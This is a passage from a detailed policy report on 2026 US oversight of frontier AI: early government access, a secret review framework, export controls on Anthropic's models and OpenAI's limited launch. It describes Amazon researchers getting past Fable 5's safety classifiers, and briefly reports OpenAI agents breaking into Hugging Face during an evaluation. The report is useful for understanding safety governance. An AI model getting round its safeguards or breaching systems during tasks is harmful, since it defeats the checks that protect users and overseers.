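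The order does not require developers to do anything. It provides for at most 30 days of access, and a developer could offer five. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* and the Congressional Research Service both describe this correctly.

The correction does not always favour the developer. The order does not limit the length of the trusted-partner stage, so a model could reach the public 60 or 90 days after the government first saw it, even if everyone followed the text. A developer that plans no partner stage has no date to count back from. It would probably use its first release to any outsider, but that is a guess about what officials would accept.

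### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

The White House originally scheduled the order's signing for 21 May 2026 and invited leading AI executives, but Trump rejected the draft hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. CBS News quoted Trump as saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

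The White House never released the May draft, and descriptions of it differ. BGR called the signed order a "scaled-back version", while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the draft "nearly identical". Both descriptions may be fair, since the main known difference is how long the government gets access. The draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, and the signed order allows 30. That commentary argues that the cut was probably right for a voluntary scheme because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Some in industry reportedly wanted 14 days.

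On those figures, the government came down 60 days, from 90 to 30, and the companies that wanted 14 days accepted 16 more. That looks like a good result for developers, though the 90 days may have been an opening bid that nobody expected to last.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives the most detailed account of a developer's part in the process. The company said it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the order, which would mean the work began around 21 April, six weeks before Trump signed. The work involved the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies.

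How much this changed the order is hard to judge. A developer would ask for the ceiling on access, the protections for secrets, the role in choosing partners and the clause on licensing. But the administration, whose order opens by condemning "overly burdensome regulation", might have written most of them unprompted. Anthropic did not say which terms, if any, it had proposed. It also had an obvious interest in presenting itself as a constructive partner, because export controls had kept its newest models off the market for most of June.

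The company also offered more than the order requests. It said it would let officials test its safeguards as well as its models, assign technical staff to work with them, provide computing power for government research and share its threat reports before publication. In return, it asked for the rules to be "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to all frontier developers, which no executive order can do. This request matches the strategy economists call raising rivals' costs, although a company that sincerely wanted safer models would ask for the same thing.

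### The framework that few people have read

On 3 August 2026, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline" two days earlier. The official would not say what it contained or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official explained that officials do not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it is unclassified.

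Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended a White House briefing on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks", and expressly leaves released open models unrestricted.

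This definition does not fit well with the order, which bases designation on cyber capability alone. A closed model that was poor at hacking but helpful with biological weapons might meet the reported definition but not the order's. A month later, companies still did not know which models would qualify. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cites one person who said the government was in effect relying on developers to recognise a frontier model when they were making one.

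During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan took the phrase to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a serious drawback because AI companies use their unreleased models in their own work. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review together. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

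Axios also found that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. The gap mattered because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during an evaluation.

A small group of companies has seen the framework's text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, and industry sent back marked-up changes. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three and Meta had not yet seen details on the morning of the briefing. Both accounts can be true if the companies had read a draft but not the final version. Forlini listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies at the briefing, while a source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Attendees could not scan or photograph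 the document, so even companies that support the framework have to rely partly on memory.

Companies that missed the briefing have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they have never read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition of left and right wanted the text published. Leaving open models out could help their developers by giving them one fewer hurdle, or hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. It also limits the framework's coverage, because many of the Chinese models that worry US officials are open. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care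 about that.

The government has released very little since August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for records and received 132 pages, nearly all redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages showed little more than that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. On 13 October Conner still described the framework as unpublished. Two days later, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a White House task force on AI had adopted its charter.

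### The clearinghouse

Early access helps defenders only if someone repairs the flaws the models find. Section 2 of the order therefore directed the Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators.

The clearinghouse coordinates who scans which software, finds vulnerabilities and checks that they are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches. Suppose three trusted partners each use a new model to scan the same widely used piece of software and report 400 possible flaws between them. Many will be duplicates and some false alarms. Without coordination, the few volunteers who maintain the software would have to sort through all 400. A clearinghouse could cut the list to, say, 60 real flaws, put the ten most dangerous at the top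 and warn hospitals and banks when the patches were ready.

This work also affects how long a developer should hold a model back. Attackers can use a released model to find the same flaws, so the trusted-partner stage should last at least until the most urgent repairs are done, though the order does not require this.

Anthropic has said it will take part. The Congressional Research Service thought the clearinghouse could strengthen defences if it supplied timely intelligence that operators could act on, but noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. A central list of unpatched flaws would also be very valuable to anyone who stole it.

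### A sample release calendar

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. How much this would delay a release depends on what else can happen during those days.

The calendar below is for a hypothetical developer with a near-final model on day 1. The 30 days of government access come from the order, and the other lengths are assumptions. In the first version, each stage starts after the previous one ends. In the second, the developer asks for a designation during training, lets outside testers work alongside the government, and improves its safeguards while trusted partners patch their systems.

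| Stage | Length | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA determination | 10 days | Days 1–10 | Before day 1 |
| Government access | 30 days | Days 11–40 | Days 1–30 |
| UK AISI and other outside testing | 14 days | Days 41–54 | Days 1–14 |
| Improvements to safeguards | 10 days | Days 55–64 | Days 31–40 |
| Trusted partners find and patch flaws | 30 days | Days 65–94 | Days 31–60 |
| Public release | | Day 95 | Day 61 |

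The parallel plan finishes 34 days sooner than the sequential plan, and it reduces the delay that government involvement adds from 40 days to 16. If the developer declined to take part, the sequential plan would drop the first two stages and finish on day 55, which is 40 days sooner. The parallel plan would still need 14 days of outside testing before the partners began, and would finish on day 45, which is 16 days sooner.

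The length of the window was worth debating because a longer one could delay release. Under the May draft's 90-day window, the model would not reach the public until day 121, even with the parallel plan. That plan would finish on day 45 if the window were 14 days, the same day as with no government access.

Some of the framework's reported terms would make the parallel plan harder to follow. Officials want a model nearly ready for release, so a developer cannot start the 30 days early with a rough version. If the developer's own staff lose access during the review, they cannot easily prepare fixes or help outside testers. A substantial change to the model might also require another review. If the developer retrained the model on days 31 to 40 and the government then took a second 30 days, partners would start on day 71 and the public would wait until day 101.

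The administration has not said whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the UK did not respond and the EU declined to comment. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, it might have to wait until day 31 for access. The public release would still fall on day 61, but the developer would get UK AISI's findings a month later than otherwise and have less time to act on them.

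### Is this licensing in practice?

The White House cites the order's text to argue that it imposes no new mandatory regulations. Officials say they work "hand-in-hand with American industry" and contrast this with what they call the Biden administration's top-down approach. BGR agreed that the order adds no mandatory regulations and called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point". The order's defenders can also point out that it contains no approval decision or penalty.

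Critics point to what happened after Trump signed the order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author's earlier argument, that the order really established an involuntary preapproval regime, had proved correct by 26 June. By then Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market and OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) likewise described the export controls on Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime".

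Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together function as one, because the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. As evidence of an approval stage, Conner cites a July report that officials had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. In Lawfare, Conner also asked who has access to the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A licensing statute would normally state publicly whether such sharing is allowed.

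Much of this dispute is about what pressures developers to comply. The framework itself is not a licence, since a developer can ignore it without breaking any rule in the order. The compulsion Conner describes comes from the Commerce Department's export powers, which predate the framework and would survive its repeal. If Conner is right that developers comply because of those powers, abolishing the framework would do little to free them, because they would face the same threat with even less idea of how to avoid it.

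Several critics dislike the arrangement because it lacks the formal procedures of a licence. An agency making rules usually publishes a proposal, takes comments and gives reasons that a court can review. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argued that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass that process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, told Nolan that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that the review could become a form of gatekeeping that favours incumbents and gives future administrations too much leverage.

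Lawyers have mostly treated the order as a first stage. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI, and Skadden thought it could become the foundation for more. According to an article in Just Security, a mandatory regime would need a government benchmark for determining when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and the order creates one while disclaiming any intention to require its use. Developers that help to improve the benchmark may therefore, even without wanting to, be helping to build a licensing system.

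The critics propose different remedies because they have different concerns. The Federation of American Scientists wants fairer decisions within the existing scheme. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluation standards, since these centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions, and the benchmark could remain secret. These changes would reduce mistakes and favouritism but take some extra time, and they would not make participation any more voluntary.

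Conner wants Congress to set the rules by statute. The statute could give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Developers would lose the formal freedom to decline, but they would be told the reasons for a decision and could challenge it in court. That could be an improvement for a developer that already feels unable to decline.

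The best evidence against the licensing view would be a case where a company released a covered frontier model without offering early access and the government did not respond. Outsiders cannot easily look for such a case because the government has not published which models it has designated.

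## Did early engagement protect developers from government orders in 2026?

Early engagement did not protect Anthropic or OpenAI from restrictions in 2026, but it may have affected how severe the restrictions were and how soon they ended. Anthropic spent weeks testing its new models with US officials before it launched them on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop supplying them to foreigners, and the company switched them off for everyone. OpenAI, which had been showing its next model to the US government for about a month, then agreed to a much smaller launch than it had planned.

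### Anthropic's contacts before the launch

In April, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to 12 American technology and financial companies under Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, and the companies were to use it to repair their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic coordinated the release with national security agencies and consulted them before adding about 40 more US companies.

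The trouble started over foreign partners' access. Anthropic sent the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The firm named in press accounts has denied any such ties. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this around the start of June. A source close to Anthropic says the company withdrew the firm's access without needing a threat.

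Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards so that Anthropic could offer it to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. They found no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

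According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company also told the government several times when it planned to launch Fable 5, and officials did not object. The company itself has claimed that the government explicitly approved the launch. Officials promise nothing by not objecting, and Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier, did not establish any government approval for launches.

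### Three days on the market

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other developers' leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

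Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Even on the official's account, less than a day passed between the first request and a binding order.

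### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, can send these letters without publishing a rule or taking comments, and had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

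Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in Boston as well as one in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. As Greenberg Traurig pointed out, many people also reached the models through other companies' software, so Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of its customers' employees too. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties in his letter, and Anthropic turned both models off worldwide. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this would happen and wanted to keep the model from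 Americans as well.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person in the world.

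It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export, since the user receives answers but never the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that its supporters thought the law did not already cover it.

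Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that every answer from a model should not count as an export just because foreign rivals could copy the model's abilities by collecting enough answers. It draws an analogy to ordinary software, where the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

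Commerce could reply that some answers, such as those that help someone build a cyberweapon, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A good legal argument would not have helped Anthropic much in June, because its models would probably have stayed off the market while a court considered it.

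### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, publicly giving the administration's account, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed controls when Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking also criticized Anthropic's attitude, telling Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

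A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic argued that the technique exposed very little. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

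Anthropic explains that its classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, are set to also block many requests that are probably harmless. This creates a buffer around the dangerous ones, and Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got into the buffer but no further.

The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained little. It is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have obtained, and Anthropic, which ran the tests, had a strong interest in getting its models back. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research.

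CAISI's role makes the government's position harder to understand. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both its original and its improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the public source for this view, and the researchers may have formed it only after the order. If Anthropic's report is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

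### How the controls ended

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, which many specialists say no developer can currently provide.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes his letter, in which he noted the company's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed off the market, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. That makes sense if officials cared more about who could use a model than about how well its safeguards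 worked.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, though that figure does not apply to jailbreaks in general. The classifier also blocks ordinary customers' harmless programming requests more often than before.

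Anthropic made four commitments on the day the controls ended. It promised to give government testers early access, to support joint research, to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and tell officials about them, and to work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Only the promise about jailbreaks deals directly with the June dispute. The rest mostly concern future models, so a disagreement over one bypass ended with Anthropic promising the government much more cooperation than before. Some of that cooperation built on work the company was already doing, and it may have wanted to do more anyway.

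Anthropic also began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would score low on what it adds, since weaker models could do the same work. With an agreed scale, the two sides might have argued about how severe the problem was instead of whether Anthropic was taking it seriously.

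### OpenAI's smaller launch

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The table compares the two cases.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
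|---|---|---|
| Contact before launch | Weeks of testing and repeated notice of the launch date | About a month of previews, including White House meetings with chief executive Sam Altman |
| When officials intervened | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Form | Binding letter with civil and criminal penalties | Request |
| Who could use the models at first | No customers; after two weeks, approved organisations could use Mythos 5 | About 20 companies, with government approval |
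| Time to wider clearance | 18 days from the order | 12 days from the limited launch to the reported "green light" on 8 July |

The month of previews did not prepare OpenAI for the government's terms. The company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such an approval process should not become "the long-term default".

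OpenAI had judged that Sol, the strongest version of the model, did not reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework, but this did not satisfy officials. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, both officials and the company considered the new model "on par" with Mythos.

OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). But it agreed to them while a binding order was keeping Anthropic's best public model off the market. Economic models of voluntary agreements predict that a company will concede more when the threat of a mandate is more credible, and officials had just carried out that threat against Anthropic.

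OpenAI also lost less, because it never had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. Its cooperation may have helped, and it may also have benefited from going second, after Anthropic and the government had spent two weeks working out how a restricted release could operate.

### Who chooses the trusted partners?

In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could get frontier models early. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relayed the report, the government would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. One of CNBC's sources said the White House would control access through Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official told CNBC that joining was "voluntary"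 and that the administration did not "provide approvals for AI releases".

The denial and the report could both be true, because a government could leave the release of a model to its developer and still choose who gets it first. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which had a list of approved organisations attached, shows that officials had already chosen who would get Mythos 5 first. The claim that they kept choosing partners after the controls ended depends mainly on CNBC's unnamed sources. It has some support from Anthropic, which said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other Glasswing partners.

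If the report is right, developers have lost control of a commercial decision as well as a security one. A place among the trusted partners may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, and a developer that does not control the list cannot promise anyone a place. Foreign customers are especially exposed to access restrictions. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the White House was restricting European access to frontier models just as the EU and several European governments joined its effort to secure AI supply chains.

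### The request about British testers

Cooperation with one government can also interfere with cooperation with another. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

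A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". But UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. Both can be true if the policy only determined which government received a model first.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the White House. A developer that had planned its release around British testing might have had to change its schedule twice in a few weeks. The request also set back independent testing because it affected the institute, which Bloomberg describes as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

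### What engagement bought

Anthropic knew whom to contact in government, and Amodei spoke to officials on the day of the order. The Commerce Department planned to meet three of the company's senior technical staff the following Monday, and officials also scheduled meetings with the CIA and the White House science adviser. A developer without such contacts would probably have needed longer to find the right people.

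Anthropic's existing relationship with CAISI probably also sped up the repair. CAISI's testers had worked with the company's models for almost two years, and they had examined both the old and new safeguards by the end of June.

Anthropic seems to have had most influence over the remedy. If the press accounts are right, officials first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, but eventually accepted a classifier aimed at one technique and promises of future cooperation. The engineers Anthropic sent to Washington may have helped bring about this considerable concession by explaining what was technically possible.

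Engagement did not give Anthropic the protections of a formal procedure. The company had a few hours' warning at most. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic said at the time that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Its testing agreement with one part of the Commerce Department did not stop another part from issuing the order. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, so the settlement was not guaranteed to last.

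Anthropic could not have relied on the new executive order either. Trump signed it only a week before the launch, and officials had until August to design the framework and had not yet done so. A developer that began 30 days of government access on the day of the signing could not have given its model to other partners until 2 July, so Anthropic would have had to postpone its launch to follow the order's path in full. Officials still complained that the company had failed to "honor" the order, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that path.

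In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of both a standard way to evaluate these risks and proportionate remedies when officials find a problem. For instance, a temporary limit on the affected feature might have given Anthropic time to train the classifier while most customers kept using Fable 5.

### Why did officials act?

Whether better engagement could have prevented the order depends on why officials issued it. If the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks said, they would probably have acted against any developer, however cooperative. The later restrictions on GPT-5.6 fit this explanation. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models counts against it, as does the fact that the government reportedly had no plans in mid-June to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

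Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the export controls. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection. The restrictions on OpenAI suggest that hostility to Anthropic was not the only reason, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order. After that request, Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that the country would deviate from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

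Axios' sources put much of the blame on poor communication. One said Anthropic and the administration "speak in different languages". If they are right, Anthropic might have avoided the order by pausing Fable 5 for a day or two while it examined Amazon's report, even if it expected to find nothing serious. In that case, a developer that engaged early could still receive an order because it handled one conversation badly.

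The partner list may have hurt Anthropic more than the bypass did. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, and that the growing list had damaged the agencies' trust in Anthropic. If so, Amazon's finding gave officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted. Engagement may even have contributed, since officials learned about the 50 additional organisations from Anthropic.

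Officials may also have wanted time to protect the government's own systems. One told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration until national security agencies had strengthened their defences. This explanation fits the most events. The smaller GPT-5.6 launch, the approved partner lists and the request about UK AISI all delayed wider access to powerful models, and officials cited the security of American systems as the reason for the UK request. But this explanation does not show why officials allowed the 9 June launch. They may not have appreciated the risk until Amazon called, or the agencies that wanted controls may not yet have persuaded the others.

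### Why these cases cannot settle the question

The June events don't provide a fair test of whether early engagement protected developers, because no American developer known to have a model as capable as Anthropic's and OpenAI's had avoided engaging with the government. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only developers known to have models at Mythos's level, had both engaged, and both faced restrictions. Other developers may have avoided restrictions because their models were weaker, since an official told Axios in June that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set.

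In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. But Moonshot is a poor comparison, because the US government cannot order a Chinese company to withdraw its model.

Counting cases could make engagement look harmful even when it helps. Suppose a very dangerous model has a 60 percent chance of drawing an order if its developer avoids officials and a 40 percent chance if its developer engages, while a less capable model has a 5 percent chance either way. If only the developers of dangerous models engage, the government will issue orders against 40 percent of the companies that engaged and 5 percent of those that did not, although engagement cut the risk for dangerous models by a third.

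Successful engagement is also hard to observe because orders that officials decide not to issue rarely make the news. The dispute over the South Korean firm is an exception. The White House says officials threatened export controls, and Anthropic did cut off the firm's access. No order followed until Amazon's report, so cooperation may have prevented one for a couple of weeks.

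## What happened when Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on terms?

In March, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. By June, Anthropic was fighting the designation in court. In this dispute the government was a customer, and the developer was trying to restrict the government's conduct.

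### What the contract allowed

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting.

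Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban because it could not see the department's prompts or switch off a deployed model, so it relied on the department to keep to the contract.

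### What the Pentagon asked for

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract the department signed allow "any lawful use".

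Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed mainly about whether the law was restrictive enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records, too many for its staff to read, and use a model to read them all and build a profile of each person. On weapons, Anthropic objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so grave.

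In February a Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News report carried by the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the dispute was mostly about who would decide which uses to allow. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. A commander would have good reason to object to that. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

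Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the department might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei said publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, but he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

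### From a social media post to a designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth directed the department to designate the company and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

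The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower than the ban in Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying products or services, directly or as a subcontractor, for national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, command or weapons. Within days, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and applied the ban to all defence contracts. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the wider ban in his post, but he had not withdrawn it by late August.

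The department relied on two laws. Congress passed one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 out of concern that a global supply chain left military systems open to attack. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The department's own 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, called it rarely used and pointed out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

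### How the department reached its decision

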